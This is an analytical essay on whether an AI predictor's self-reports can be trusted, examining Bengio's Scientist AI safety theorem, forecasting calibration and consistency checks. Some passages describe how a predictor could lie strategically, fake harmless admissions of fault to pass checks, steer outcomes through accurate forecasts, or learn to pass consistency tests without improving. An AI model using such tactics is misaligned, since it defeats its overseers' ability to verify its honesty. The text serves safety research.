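An honestly mistaken predictor judges its own accuracy from the same evidence that misled it, so it will answer differently from a sound predictor only if that evidence contains some sign of the problem. If its records show that people have tested very few agents of the candidate's type, or that reports about them conflict, it may well rate its harm estimates for them as unreliable. If nothing in the records hints at the hazard, as with the message board that OpenAI's agents improvised, it will give the same assurance as a sound predictor, with the same confidence, because any coherent forecaster expects its own probabilities to be right. Asking what an estimate rests on would be more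 useful than asking whether it is reliable, because people can then check whether the records exist and how many there are.

A poorly calibrated predictor can still describe its own calibration accurately if the miscalibration doesn't affect its answers about itself. For example, a predictor that has been given the scores of its past forecasts might correctly answer that it is overconfident about software bugs. But if it is overconfident on unfamiliar inputs, the question "how accurate are you on new kinds of agent?" may itself be an unfamiliar input, in which case its answer will be overconfident too.

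Poor calibration sometimes shows up as inconsistency, which people can check with arithmetic. For example, the predicted chance that an agent harms people by copying itself to outside servers should not exceed the predicted chance that it harms people at all. If a sound predictor passed a set of such checks 99% of the time and a badly calibrated one passed 60% of the time, a pass would multiply the odds that the predictor is sound rather than badly calibrated by 1.65, much more than the predictor's own assurance does. But a predictor can be perfectly consistent and still wrong, so the developer learns little about honest error from a pass.

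A predictor's assurance that it is reliable can be evidence of strategic falsehood. A predictor that lies to get its design deployed may give that assurance more often than a sound predictor, which sometimes has real doubts to report. In the table, the assurance makes strategic falsehood slightly more likely (10% to 10.6%), while an admission of fault almost rules it out. If strategic falsehood were the developer's only worry and made up the whole 30%, the assurance would lower confidence in the predictor from 70% to 69%, and an admission would raise it to 92%.

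That does not give the developer a way to catch a lying predictor. A predictor capable of strategic falsehood might also work out how often a sound one admits to faults, and admit to some harmless ones at the same rate. In this example, a sound predictor admits to a fault 5% of the time. If a lying one does too, a and b are both 95%, and neither answer changes the odds that the predictor is sound.

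## Why a coherent predictor always expects to be right

A coherent predictor, meaning one whose probabilities obey the rules of probability, must expect its own forecast to beat any different forecast it is shown. This is true of terrible forecasters as well as excellent ones. Both can vouch for their own numbers without lying, so a developer can't use a predictor's confidence in itself to judge how good it is.

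### The Brier score

The Brier score, which meteorologists introduced in 1950, is the squared difference between a forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 20% scores 0.64 if the event happens and 0.04 if it doesn't.

Suppose a predictor believes that the probability of an event is p but reports q. By its own lights, it should expect a penalty of

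p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (p − q)²

The first term on the right is the same whatever the predictor reports, and the second is zero only if q equals p. The predictor therefore expects the lowest penalty from reporting what it believes. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property strictly proper, and like such rules because they reward honesty.

q can also be somebody else's forecast. By the same formula, the predictor expects the other forecaster to do worse by (p − q)². For example, the predictor might give a candidate agent a 1% chance of causing severe harm, while a team of outside reviewers gives it 20%.

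| | Predictor's forecast of 1% | Reviewers' forecast of 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Expected penalty if the true rate is 1% | 0.0099 | 0.0460 |
| Expected penalty if the true rate is 20% | 0.1961 | 0.1600 |

The predictor's forecast is 1%, so it calculates the top row and concludes that its own forecast is much better. The reviewers calculate the bottom row and conclude the opposite. Each calculation uses only the forecast it started from. A developer who asks the predictor how large a penalty it expects will get p(1 − p), which they could have calculated from the 1% themselves. A more extreme forecast makes the answer look better still, since at 0.1% the expected penalty falls to about 0.001.

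The result covers only rivals whose forecasts the predictor has already taken into account, and a developer can make use of that limit. Suppose an engineer is about to read the agent's code and will then know for certain whether it would do harm. The predictor should expect the engineer's penalty to be 0 and its own to be 0.0099. A coherent predictor can therefore identify who is likely to forecast better than it does, and what they would have to examine, even though it can't expect any particular number to score better than its own.

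### Immodest methods

In *Immodest Inductive Methods* (1971), the philosopher David Lewis looked for a way to choose between inductive methods, which are rules for turning evidence into degrees of belief. Choosing the method with the highest estimated accuracy already requires an inductive method to make the estimate. Lewis compared this to consumer magazines that rank one another, where readers must know which magazine to read before they can find out which is best.

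Lewis called a method immodest if, by its own estimate, no rival is more accurate. Anyone who fully trusted a method that rated a rival more accurate would have to switch to that rival, so a lack of immodesty is a good reason not to trust a method. But immodesty is a poor reason to trust one, and Lewis concluded that it is necessary for a good method but not sufficient.

To see how many methods this requirement eliminates, Lewis applied it to a family of methods devised by Rudolf Carnap. These methods add an imaginary sample of λ things, spread evenly over the possible kinds, to the real sample. Suppose someone has seen one agent, it was safe, and λ is 2, so the imaginary sample has one safe agent and one unsafe agent. The chance that the next agent is safe is then (1 + 1)/(1 + 2), or two thirds. With a larger λ, the real sample changes the estimate less.

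Lewis proved that, on his measure of accuracy, exactly one method in the family is immodest for any given evidence. If every agent seen so far was of the same kind, that method is the one with λ = 0. After one safe agent, it assigns probability 1 to the next being safe too. Lewis thought this plainly unreasonable and blamed his measure of accuracy or the narrowness of the family. His result also depends on counting errors in circumstances that the evidence has already ruled out. If those errors aren't counted, every method in the family is immodest, so requiring immodesty eliminates none of them.

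### Dawid's theorem

A single forecast can be unlucky, so a forecaster might be more open to doubt about a long record. A. P. Dawid, in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), showed that a coherent forecaster who gets feedback has no such doubts. Each day the forecaster gives a probability of rain for the next day. Someone else picks out a set of test days and compares the proportion on which it rained with the average forecast for those days. Dawid proved that the forecaster must give probability 1 to the two figures converging, under these conditions:

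- The forecaster learns what happened each day before making the next forecast.
- All the forecasts follow from one probability distribution, fixed at the start and updated on the evidence.
- Whoever picks the test days decides on each day before its weather is known. (Otherwise they could pick only the dry ones.)
- The number of test days grows without limit.

If the test days are those on which the forecast was close to 30%, the forecaster is certain that it will rain on about 30% of them in the long run. In other words, the forecaster is certain of being well calibrated.

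The error on a single day is the outcome, 1 or 0, minus the forecast. The forecaster expects this error to be zero on average, because a forecaster who expected it to lean one way would already have moved the forecast. The running total of the errors therefore behaves like the total winnings from a series of fair bets, which mathematicians call a martingale. Positive and negative errors tend to cancel, and since each has a variance of at most 1/4, the average error over n test days has a standard deviation of at most 1/(2√n). After 10,000 test days, that is half a percentage point. Dawid used a standard theorem about martingales to show that the average error goes to zero.

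This argument doesn't depend on what the weather does. The statistician Joseph Kadane, in a comment published with the paper, described a person who is sure that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and on no even-numbered day. That person is coherent, but Kadane expected them to be wrong about the weather before long.

The theorem shook Dawid's confidence in coherence as a general theory of rationality. Suppose that each day a forecaster names a temperature that, in their view, the next day's maximum is equally likely to be above or below, and that the maximum is above it on 80 days out of 100. By the forecaster's own probabilities, the chance of at least 80 was less than one in a billion. But the next forecast already takes those 100 days into account, so the forecaster must still consider the maximum equally likely to be above or below it. Dawid concluded that a forecaster who corrects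 such forecasts for past miscalibration is being incoherent.

He saw no such difficulty for a constructed system, such as a program for medical diagnosis. People use such a program tentatively, and they change or discard it when its predictions clearly conflict with reality. An AI predictor is also a constructed system, so its developers can have the doubts about it that it cannot have itself, provided they have outcomes to compare its predictions with.

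The condition about feedback also matters for the Scientist AI, because the honest posterior P_n rests on a fixed dataset. Suppose it gives each of 1,000 agent designs a 1% chance of causing severe harm, and the only reason is a 1% chance that all of them share a fatal flaw. The expected number of harmful designs is 10, but under the predictor's own probabilities the actual number must be either 0 or 1,000. It can therefore predict that its forecasts for these designs will not match the frequency of harm, and still give 1% for each design. A developer can't discover this by asking about one design at a time, but can by asking for the chance that more than half of them are harmful. The predictor will answer 1%, whereas the chance would be practically zero if the risks were independent.

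### Oakes, Belot and the replies

Dawid had wondered whether some distribution could be well calibrated whatever happened, and thought it doubtful but not impossible. David Oakes (1985), in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, proved that none could. For any forecaster, we can imagine a world in which the chance of rain depends on the forecast but never equals it. For example, the chance is 80% when the forecast is 30%, and 30% when the forecast is 70%. The forecaster will be miscalibrated in this world, despite having been certain beforehand of being calibrated.

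The example looks contrived because weather doesn't respond to forecasts, but the agents that a predictor monitors might respond to its predictions. Bengio already worries that a clever agent could search for questions that its guardrail gets wrong.

Gordon Belot (2013), in *Bayesian Orgulity* ("orgulity" is an old word for pride), turned Dawid's unease into an objection to Bayesianism as an account of rationality. He granted that Bayesian confidence is sometimes well founded. For example, an agent trying to learn a coin's bias is practically certain to succeed if it rules out no possible bias at the start. But Bayesian agents are just as confident about problems on which failure is normal.

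In one of these problems, the agent sees an endless sequence of 0s and 1s, one digit at a time, and has to work out whether it is the binary expansion of a rational number, which means it eventually repeats forever. An opponent could show a repeating pattern until the agent is 90% sure the number is rational, break the pattern until the agent is 90% sure it is irrational, then start again. The full sequence never settles into repetition, so the number is irrational, but the agent keeps returning to the wrong answer. Before seeing the first digit, the agent assigns probability 0 to encountering any sequence on which it fails in this way.

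Belot argues that failure is typical for agents who are open-minded in a certain sense. A game illustrates his notion of "typical", which comes from topology. Two players take turns adding as many digits as they like to a series. A set of series counts as negligibly small if the second player can always keep the finished series out of it, however the first player plays. The series on which an open-minded agent finds the truth form such a set, because the second player can use the trick above.

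In *Bayesian Convergence to the Truth and the Metaphysics of Possible Worlds* (2015), Simon Huttegger replies that Belot's concerns largely disappear if we consider a large but finite number of observations instead of an infinite series. Another reply is that the agent's certainty depends on countable additivity, the assumption that the probabilities of infinitely many mutually exclusive events add up to the probability that one of them happens. Bayesians who don't require this assumption can allow an agent to be humble. Belot makes the same complaint in *Objectivity and Bias*, saying that Bayesian approaches rule out humility in some situations where failure is typical.

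The reply about finite observations seems right to me in practice, and a developer will only have finitely many outcomes. But while it defends Bayesian rationality, it doesn't make a predictor's confidence in itself informative, since Kadane's rain forecaster is as sure of the next ten days as of the infinite future.

### What a contradiction can show

Checking a predictor's answers for coherence can give people a reason to distrust it, but not a reason to trust it. They can do this without waiting for any outcome, by asking for the probability of A, of not-A, and of A and B together, and seeing whether the answers are consistent. Suppose A is "the agent copies itself to outside servers" and B is "the agent causes severe harm". If the predictor answers 2%, 98% and 3%, at least one answer is wrong, because A and B together cannot be more likely than A alone.

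A consistency check can show that a set of forecasts is wrong, but not that it is right. Answers of 0.2%, 99.8% and 0.1% would pass, but so would 20%, 80% and 10%, under which the agent would be a hundred times as likely to copy itself and do severe harm.

In the Scientist AI, such a failure has a definite meaning. P_n is coherent by construction, so a contradiction between the network's answers shows that Q has departed from P_n on at least one of the questions. A pass leaves open whether P_n is close to the truth. (Whether a formal system can prove its own consistency is a separate question, which belongs to mathematical logic.)

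A contradiction also doesn't show which answer to change. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a forecaster who puts a candidate's chance of winning by at least 1% of the vote at 40%, and by at least 5% at 50%. Moving both forecasts to 45% removes the contradiction and lowers the total Brier penalty whatever happens. The penalty falls from 0.41 to 0.405 if the candidate loses or wins by less than 1%, from 0.61 to 0.505 if the margin is between 1% and 5%, and from 0.61 to 0.605 if it is larger. The statistician Bruno de Finetti showed that incoherent forecasts always have a coherent replacement that lowers the penalty whatever happens. But not every coherent replacement does. Raising the 40% to 50% also removes the contradiction, but it increases the penalty from 0.41 to 0.50 if the candidate loses.

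### Regnault's thermometers

Hasok Chang's *Inventing Temperature* (2004) describes how physicists had to choose between thermometers without knowing the true temperatures. To find out whether mercury expands evenly as it gets hotter, a physicist has to measure its temperature with a thermometer they already trust.

In the 1840s, the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault found a way to test thermometers without having one already known to be accurate. He required only that thermometers of the same type agree with each other when they measure the same thing. Mercury thermometers failed this test. Those made from different kinds of glass agreed at the freezing and boiling points of water, where their makers had calibrated them, but differed by several degrees above 300°C. Air thermometers did much better, since their readings stayed close together even when he filled them with air at different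 densities.

Self-consistency eliminated bad instruments here because Regnault varied the glass, which should have made no difference but affected the readings. It did not prove that air thermometers were correct, because if air had expanded unevenly in the same way at every density he tried, they would all have agreed on the wrong temperature.

A developer can copy the method by varying a question's wording, order or units and checking whether the answer changes. The important difference from comparing neighbouring mercury thermometers is that a developer can train a predictor to agree with itself.

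### Does consistency track accuracy?

In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) proposed these checks for systems whose answers people are not skilled enough to grade. They found that a chess engine gave opposing evaluations of equivalent positions, and that GPT-4 forecast sports records that got better and then worse. An AI judge granted a defendant bail only after the researchers added a felony to the defendant's record.

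Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, then measured whether consistent forecasters are also accurate. They used ten checks and measured each violation by the profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecasts. OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model of that time, failed the negation check on 58% of the pairs built from forecasting-platform questions. (A failure was about as bad as giving the two main American parties a combined 110% chance of winning the presidency.)

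One check tests whether the probability of A, multiplied by the probability of B given A, equals the probability of both. Among the forecasters Paleka and colleagues tested, those that did worse on this check also tended to have worse Brier scores. The correlation was 0.92 on the platform questions and 0.71 on questions drawn from news articles. For the negation check, the correlations were 0.60 and −0.36, so on the news questions the forecasters that contradicted themselves more were, if anything, slightly more accurate. The researchers note that they tested few forecasters and that better models may simply be both more consistent and more accurate.

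Newer models are more consistent in some respects. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports excellent scores for most of the models it tested on two checks that compare the possible outcomes of a single event. In *OptimismBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 never rated two things together as more likely than one of them alone. But on questions where the probability should move steadily in one direction as some quantity increases, the model's estimates moved the wrong way 29% of the time. A developer who ran only the first of these two tests on Opus would have found no inconsistency.

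A model's measured coherence also depends on how people read off its probabilities. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) asked the open-weight model Qwen3.8-27B for the probabilities of statements and their negations. The average violation was 0.122 when the model wrote its probability in words and 0.293 when the researchers took it from the model's first output token.

Some evidence also supports using consistency as a proxy for accuracy. *Martingale Score* (He and Shirado, 2025) tested whether a model's starting opinion predicts which way its reasoning will move that opinion. It shouldn't, for the same reason that a coherent forecaster can't foresee the direction of its own errors. The size of this fault predicted the models' accuracy on questions with known answers.

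A correlation between consistency and accuracy across models doesn't mean that making one model more consistent will make it more accurate. Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's forecasts to make them more consistent and saw no reliable gain in accuracy. Yuan and colleagues ran a larger test on 1,587 questions from May to July 2026, using OpenAI's GPT-5.1 with web search. For each question, they generated several logically related ones, then revised the forecasts in different ways.

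| How they revised the forecasts | Change in Brier penalty | Change in violations of the rule that exclusive, exhaustive outcomes sum to 100% |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 rewrote them to be consistent | +4.0% | −100% |
| A formula found the nearest consistent numbers | −2.8% | −100% |
| A model trained for accuracy and consistency revised them | −9.3% | −86% |
| The same, without the training for consistency | −9.7% | −52% |
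| The same as the third row, without seeing GPT-5.1's reasoning | −2.7% | −82% |

Two sets of forecasts were perfectly consistent, and one of them was the only set less accurate than the original. Dropping the training for consistency made no significant difference to accuracy, while hiding GPT-5.1's reasoning removed most of the improvement. The reasoning contained evidence about the world that the trained model could use to decide which of two conflicting forecasts to change.

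For a certificate, a contradiction between the predictor's answers survives the deletion test, because it counts against the predictor whichever answer is wrong. A record of passes is worth less, and its value depends on who wrote the questions and how the predictor was trained. Yuan and colleagues had one language model write the related questions and another check them, but people then read 150 of the approved groups and found no mistakes. A forecaster that answers 50% to everything would pass seven of Paleka and colleagues' ten checks, including the one on negation. Paleka and colleagues also warn that a model trained on such checks could learn to pass them without forecasting any better. A developer who wants the checks to keep catching faults has to leave some of them out of training.

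## What the formal safety argument for Scientist AI proves and what it assumes

LawZero's safety theorem is about the training process, so it doesn't depend on the finished predictor's answers about itself. Bengio and colleagues prove that the probability of training a dangerous predictor is at most the product of two numbers, and they argue that this product is tiny. LawZero (2026) announced the result in July as a formal case that rests on assumptions, not as an absolute guarantee.

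The forum post *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* criticises the proposal in general, arguing that it neglects the consequences of success and will run into the same alignment failures as agentic AI. The theorem answers part of this criticism, because it concerns goals that might arise inside the predictor. But it does not cover misuse or agents built on the predictor, so any such agent would need its own safety case.

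### Training that ignores consequences

A forecaster who can affect an outcome may be rewarded for doing so. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* describes a footballer playing for Brazil at the World Cup who predicts a loss and then throws the game. Consequence-invariant training removes this reward, and the same condition applies to choosing which saved version of the network to keep. Developers can still train the predictor to forecast consequences, including those of its own answers.

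Bengio and colleagues illustrate the formal version with a counter that moves one step left or right each turn. The chance of a step to the right equals the predictor's public forecast, as long as that forecast is between 25% and 75%. A predictor could steer the counter towards +10 by forecasting 75% whenever the counter is below 10 and 25% whenever it is above. These forecasts would all be accurate, so checking them against outcomes would not expose the steering.

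Swapping left and right turns this predictor into one that steers towards −10. Consequence-invariant training has to treat the two alike, so it cannot favour +10 over −10. The condition still allows some kinds of steering. For example, a predictor that steers towards 0 satisfies it because that predictor is its own mirror image. Bengio and colleagues also concede that the condition is hard to test or certify from a system's behaviour, although they expect that developers could write an objective that satisfies it by construction.

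### Which predictors count as dangerous

People first choose a harmful event, H, such as severe psychological harm to many users of a chatbot. The guardrail checks the predicted increase in the log-odds of H against its threshold, α, one answer at a time. Many small increases could add up, so the theorem judges a predictor by its whole deployment:

a_H(Q) = logit P_n(H | Q answers behind its guardrail) − logit P_n(H | Q never answers)

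Here "logit" means log-odds, and a negative result counts as zero. The quantity a_H(Q) is the residual risk, the extra risk that remains after the guardrail is applied. A predictor is dangerous if its residual risk exceeds A_safe, a limit that people set. For example, if P_n gives H a probability of 0.1% when the system stays silent and 1% when it answers, the residual risk is about 2.3. That predictor is dangerous if the limit is 1, but not if it is 3.

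This definition treats abstaining as the cautious option. It would not suit an earthquake warning system, and Bengio and colleagues note that settings where abstaining is risky need a separate analysis.

### The bound and its proof

The training loss, J(Q), measures how far the predictor Q is from the honest posterior, P_n, and is zero only when the two match on every query. The proof groups predictors into narrow bands of roughly equal loss. This matters because randomly initialised networks are usually too inaccurate to sustain a complicated harmful plan, so the fact that most of them are harmless is weak evidence that accurate networks are too.

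The bound uses two numbers:

- R_shell is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any loss band before training, when the networks are random.
- C_bad is a limit on how much training can multiply that fraction, in any band and at any step.

Write ν_t for the distribution of predictors that training could have produced after t steps. The theorem states that

ν_t(Q is dangerous) ≤ C_bad × R_shell

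In the proof, the total probability of a dangerous predictor is a sum over the bands. Each term is the probability that the trained predictor is in that band, multiplied by the fraction of trained predictors in the band that are dangerous. That fraction is at most C_bad times its value before training, which was at most R_shell, so it is at most C_bad × R_shell in every band. The total is a weighted average of these fractions, so it is also at most C_bad × R_shell.

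If at most one in a billion predictors in any band is dangerous before training, and training multiplies that fraction by at most 1,000, the probability of ending up with a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million. If training could multiply it by a billion, the bound would be 1, which rules nothing out. The algebra is correct, but Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can directly compute either number in practice. The case for safety therefore depends on their arguments that the numbers are small.

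### Could training favour dangerous predictors?

The argument for a small C_bad is that, among predictors with the same loss, a consequence-invariant objective does not favour those whose answers would lead to H. Training could still concentrate on these dangerous predictors, but only if danger happened to correlate with something training does respond to, such as the curvature of the loss. Consequence-invariance therefore makes a small C_bad plausible but does not prove it, so the theorem has to assume that C_bad is small enough to be useful.

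An older objection bears on this assumption. *Some reasons why a predictor wants to be a consequentialist* argues that the model that best predicts its data is likely to be a consequentialist, meaning a system that chooses outputs for their effects, because consequentialists are more general than collections of heuristics. If so, training for accuracy might favour goal-directed networks even though nobody rewards goals, and the correlation would hardly be accidental.

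Bengio and colleagues reply that a goal-directed process inside the network would either show up in the predictor's explanations or have to sustain a coordinated pattern of errors, which the loss penalises. I think this is a reason to expect such predictors to be rare, but it doesn't fully answer the claim that training might favour them. Bengio and colleagues also propose testing this more directly by taking predictors with similar losses and checking whether their gradients, curvature or other features visible to training predict which ones are dangerous. If so, C_bad may be large.

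### One false belief instead of ten thousand errors

The argument for a small R_shell is that serious harm requires many errors that fit together. Bengio (2025) illustrated this with the game of Go in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, a talk on the research programme. If about one move in 100 is good enough and a player needs about 100 such moves to win, random play wins with probability 0.01^100, or 10^−200.

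The 2026 paper applies the same reasoning to a predictor that acts as a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. Causing severe harm might require 10,000 errors, with the guardrail approving harmful replies on 100 critical turns with each of 100 users. If 1% of the predictors in a loss band make any given error, and the errors are independent, the fraction that make all of them is 0.01^10,000, or 10^−20000. Bengio and colleagues add that the 1% is only illustrative and that the theorem does not assume independence. R_shell is the actual fraction of predictors that make the whole pattern of errors.

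Without independence, the fraction could be far larger. Suppose one predictor in 1,000 in the band wrongly predicts that agreeing with a distressed user's suspicions will calm the user. That one mistake could lead each of those predictors to approve all 10,000 harmful replies, without any plan or coordination between errors. The dangerous fraction would then be at least one in 1,000, compared with 10^−20000 if the errors were independent.

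A network that generalises well is especially likely to make errors of this kind, because it uses the same belief to answer many questions. The argument for the predictor's accuracy relies on this reuse, since one underlying fact is supposed to explain many different records. But the network can reuse a false belief in the same way.

Bengio and colleagues partly answer this. An error that affects many answers tends to increase the loss, which moves the predictor into a different band, and they require training to give questions about harm at least a minimum weight. But 10,000 chatbot replies might be a very small share of the questions the predictor can answer, so the loss could increase only slightly. And moving to a higher-loss band doesn't make a predictor safe, because R_shell is the worst fraction over all the bands.

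The paper's appendix gives a more careful version of the argument. The simplest case assumes that a predictor's errors point in a random direction in a space with one dimension for each independent way of being wrong. If a harm depends on 10,000 of 100 million dimensions, those dimensions will contain about 0.01% of the total squared error on average, and a much larger share is exponentially unlikely. According to the appendix, this can fail if the harmful errors lie along directions in which predictors with the same loss commonly vary. A popular false belief would be one such direction.

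The theorem doesn't cover honest, uncoordinated mistakes, but a predictor that makes 10,000 related mistakes can still meet the definition of dangerous, whether the cause is a hidden goal or ordinary approximation error. The reasons for expecting dangerous predictors to be rare are much more convincing when the cause is a hidden goal than when it is a shared false belief.

### Probes can refute but not certify

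Bengio and colleagues suggest a way to test whether R_shell is small. Researchers would initialise and train many predictors independently, see which loss bands they fall into, and then search those bands for dangerous predictors by red-teaming or another adversarial method. Finding many dangerous predictors in one narrow band would refute the claim that R_shell is small.

If researchers examined 1,000 independently trained predictors and found no dangerous ones, they could rule out only rates above about 0.3%, as with the 1,000 simulated runs of the candidate. This would not establish the claim, because 0.3% is very far from 10^−20000. R_shell is even harder to measure because it concerns random networks that have a low loss before any training, and almost none do. Bengio and colleagues say certification would need structural arguments or properly calibrated sampling from the loss bands,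 and they point to physicists' methods for counting rare states.

The researchers would also need a way to recognise a dangerous predictor. The definition refers to P_n, which nobody can compute for a realistic world, so they might have to begin with small artificial worlds where they can compute it exactly.

### The honest posterior is both target and judge

The circularity in the argument comes from using P_n both as the target of training and as the source of the probabilities that determine whether a predictor counts as dangerous. If P_n underrates a hazard, that hazard won't make any predictor count as dangerous, however much harm would result.

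In the chatbot example, suppose that agreeing with users' suspicions actually raises the chance of severe harm from 0.1% to 5%, but the dataset contains no long-term follow-up of users, so P_n gives 0.1% whether or not the chatbot agrees. Every predictor then has a residual risk of zero, even one that approves all of these replies, so R_shell is zero and the bound is perfect. Training Q to match P_n more closely would not help, because a perfect match would also approve the replies.

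Machine-learning systems often fail when they meet conditions that differ from their training. Defining danger in this way addresses that problem because the same P_n describes both the training target and the deployment, so if Q can be brought close enough to P_n, it will behave as expected under P_n. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that safety is therefore relative to P_n and not to the true distribution P\*, and that their theorems don't settle whether the finite dataset contains enough information to recognise the relevant hazards.

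### Guardrail adequacy

Even by its own probabilities, P_n might be dangerous when people deploy it behind the guardrail. Bengio and colleagues therefore need a separate condition, guardrail adequacy:

a_H(P_n) ≤ A_safe

If this condition fails, P_n is itself a dangerous predictor, and successful training leads towards it.

The rule for individual answers does not guarantee adequacy. Suppose α is 0.01 and the system releases 1,000 answers, each of which raises the log-odds of H by 0.005. Every answer passes, but if the increases add up, the total is 5, which multiplies the odds by about 148 and raises a probability of 0.01% to about 1.5%. With an A_safe of 1, this deployment would be well over the limit.

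Bengio and colleagues say that developers must check or assume adequacy for each harmful event and each way of deploying the system. They suggest dividing a total risk budget among a limited number of answers. For example, a budget of 1 divided among 1,000 answers would allow each answer to increase the risk by 0.001. But a developer would first have to establish how the risks of separate answers combine. Adding them up might be wrong, because two answers that are harmless separately could together give someone a working recipe for a toxin.

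Adequacy also doesn't protect against hazards that P_n underrates, because it relies on P_n to assess P_n's own deployment. In the chatbot example, a_H(P_n) is zero. Since nobody can compute P_n, a developer who checked adequacy by asking Q would be relying on another self-report.

The paper offers a simpler fallback argument for readers who doubt that C_bad is small. If Q approaches P_n as training continues, and P_n meets the adequacy condition, then the deployed system becomes safe in the limit. This argument doesn't need C_bad or R_shell, but it applies only at the end of training, whereas the main theorem covers every step. Bengio and colleagues assume that Q approaches P_n on the kinds of question that users ask, and they accept that after any finite amount of training Q may be overconfident on some rare questions.

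### What connects the posterior to the world

Two assumptions connect P_n to the true distribution. The first is that the model class is realizable, meaning that at least one candidate causal model is correct. Bengio and colleagues support this by pointing out that the models can use natural language, mathematics and computer code of any length, which is enough to express every known scientific theory.

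In an earlier essay, *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, Bengio made the weaker claim that the candidates would include a correct hypothesis, or at least the best one a human could conceive by combining existing theories. The difference matters for new kinds of agent, because the best such theory might still miss how these agents fail.

The other assumption is that the data are informative, meaning that as the dataset grows, it eventually reveals everything about the correct model that observable facts could reveal. But a developer has to decide using the dataset available now, and the assumption can hold even if that dataset contains little of the truth. A correct model of how agents cooperate in secret could be among the candidates and still have a low probability, because nobody has yet recorded an agent doing it.

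Bengio and colleagues also require every future event to share its causal mechanism with some past event. This is easy to accept for falling objects, because the laws of physics don't change. A new agent also obeys those laws, but the requirement is less reassuring in its case because past records may contain very little about the patterns of behaviour that matter.

### The predictor's checks on itself

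The design uses Q to check its own work at several points, most importantly in the guardrail. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. Q estimates a 55% chance that they would and a 30% chance that releasing this answer would cause harm, so the system withholds the 55% figure. The guardrail can block an accurate answer that would be dangerous in the wrong hands, but because it relies on Q's estimate of harm, it cannot catch a danger that Q underrates.

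Q also scores its own explanations, the intermediate statements that it averages over. A component called the Explainer proposes them, and Fornasiere and colleagues describe this setup as a generator held accountable by a neutral estimator. The scoring can catch a plausible explanation that doesn't support its conclusion, because the probabilities of the steps and the conclusion will conflict. People can also read the statements and notice, for example, that one of them involves a hidden agent. But if Q wrongly gives a high probability to the statement that agreeing with users calms them down, the conclusion will be consistent with that statement, and the scoring won't catch the error. Bengio and colleagues say that the Explainer saves computation and is not an independent source of truth.

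The last check concerns self-fulfilling predictions. Suppose that savers watch a public forecast of whether their bank will collapse. If the forecast is 5%, they stay calm and the chance of collapse is 5%, but if it is 90%, they rush to withdraw their money and the chance is 90%. Either forecast would be accurate once released, so the surrounding program has to pick one by explicit, audited criteria, and it may use Q's harm estimates to choose the safer one. This prevents the network from making the choice invisibly. It doesn't test whether the harm estimates are right, and the bank's survival wouldn't test them either, because the forecast helped bring it about.

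None of these checks would pass the deletion test as evidence that Q is accurate. They may still make the system safer if Q is accurate, and the contradictions they expose are useful evidence that Q is inaccurate.

### Eliciting latent knowledge

A predictor might have information that its answers leave out. In 2021, Paul Christiano and colleagues posed the problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), which is how to make a model's outputs reflect its internal beliefs. The problem is hard because developers can train answers only on things they can observe and label. Suppose a model has detected from an agent's logs that the agent is hiding something, but the reviewers who labeled the training data missed it. The model might learn to answer as the reviewers would.

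The Scientist AI's solution relies on a latent variable that represents whether each recorded claim is true. Training makes the predictor estimate this variable even in fields where nobody has labelled such claims as true or false, so users can ask directly whether a claim is true. The hope is that language is regular enough for the predictor to correctly interpret statements it has never seen labelled.

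In his talk, Bengio described the result as a partial solution. He imagined a predictor that answers "true", "false" or "unknown". He argued that, with enough data and computing power, it might withhold things it could have deduced, but people could trust its confident answers. That would be enough for a guardrail, which can block an action whenever the predictor is unsure.

Future harm is rarely certain, so Bengio suggests that a developer ask whether the posterior probability that an agent will cause severe harm is within a range, such as 0.05% to 0.2%. Like a statement in arithmetic, that claim is either true or false given the prior and the dataset, and a predictor with enough computing power could work it out. If the guarantee applied, a developer who received a confident yes could rule out poor calibration and strategic falsehood as explanations for an estimate of 0.1%. The estimate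 could still be an honest error, because the claim is about the posterior, P_n, which may itself be wrong about the agent. The guarantee is also asymptotic, and nobody can tell from the answer whether a particular predictor has had enough training for it to apply.

Bengio and colleagues accept that beliefs the network cannot put into words may remain hidden. They argue that the safety theorem doesn't require a full solution to ELK, because a hidden process aimed at causing harm would still have to produce the coordinated errors they expect to be rare. That argument therefore depends on the same two numbers, C_bad and R_shell.

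When a listener asked which part of the programme was most likely to prove difficult, Bengio said that the meaning of the latent variables might drift, so that a statement such as "this action harms someone" would come to mean something else inside the predictor. He has arguments that this shouldn't happen but cannot completely rule it out, and he suggested tests that compare the predictor's use of such statements with an ordinary language model's. These tests could reveal a misinterpretation unique to the predictor, but not one that both systems learned from the same text.

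## Limits on self-verification in mathematical logic

A developer who doubts the predictor's word could ask it for a proof instead. People can check a proof line by line without trusting whoever wrote it, but the developer may also want a reason to trust the axioms and rules of inference it uses. Justifying them with another proof from the same axioms and rules would be circular, as relying on the predictor's self-reports is. Kurt Gödel in 1931 and Martin Löb in 1955 proved theorems that limit what a system can prove about its own reliability.

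### Gödel's second incompleteness theorem

A formal system consists of axioms and rules for deriving new statements from them, all precise enough for a computer program to check. It is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. Gödel found a way to encode statements and proofs as whole numbers. The statement "no proof in this system ends in 0 = 1" then becomes a statement about whole numbers, which a system for arithmetic can express.

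Gödel's second incompleteness theorem states that a system cannot prove this claim about itself if it meets four conditions:

- The system is consistent.
- A program can tell which statements are axioms.
- The system contains enough arithmetic to reason about its own proofs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems*, the standard arguments need something like primitive recursive arithmetic. This is weaker than Peano arithmetic, the usual set of axioms for the whole numbers.
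- The system's formula for "provable" obeys three rules, which appear in Löb's proof below.

The logician Dan Willard found weak systems that do not meet the arithmetic condition and can prove their own consistency. They cannot prove that every pair of numbers has a product, a fact Gödel's construction requires.

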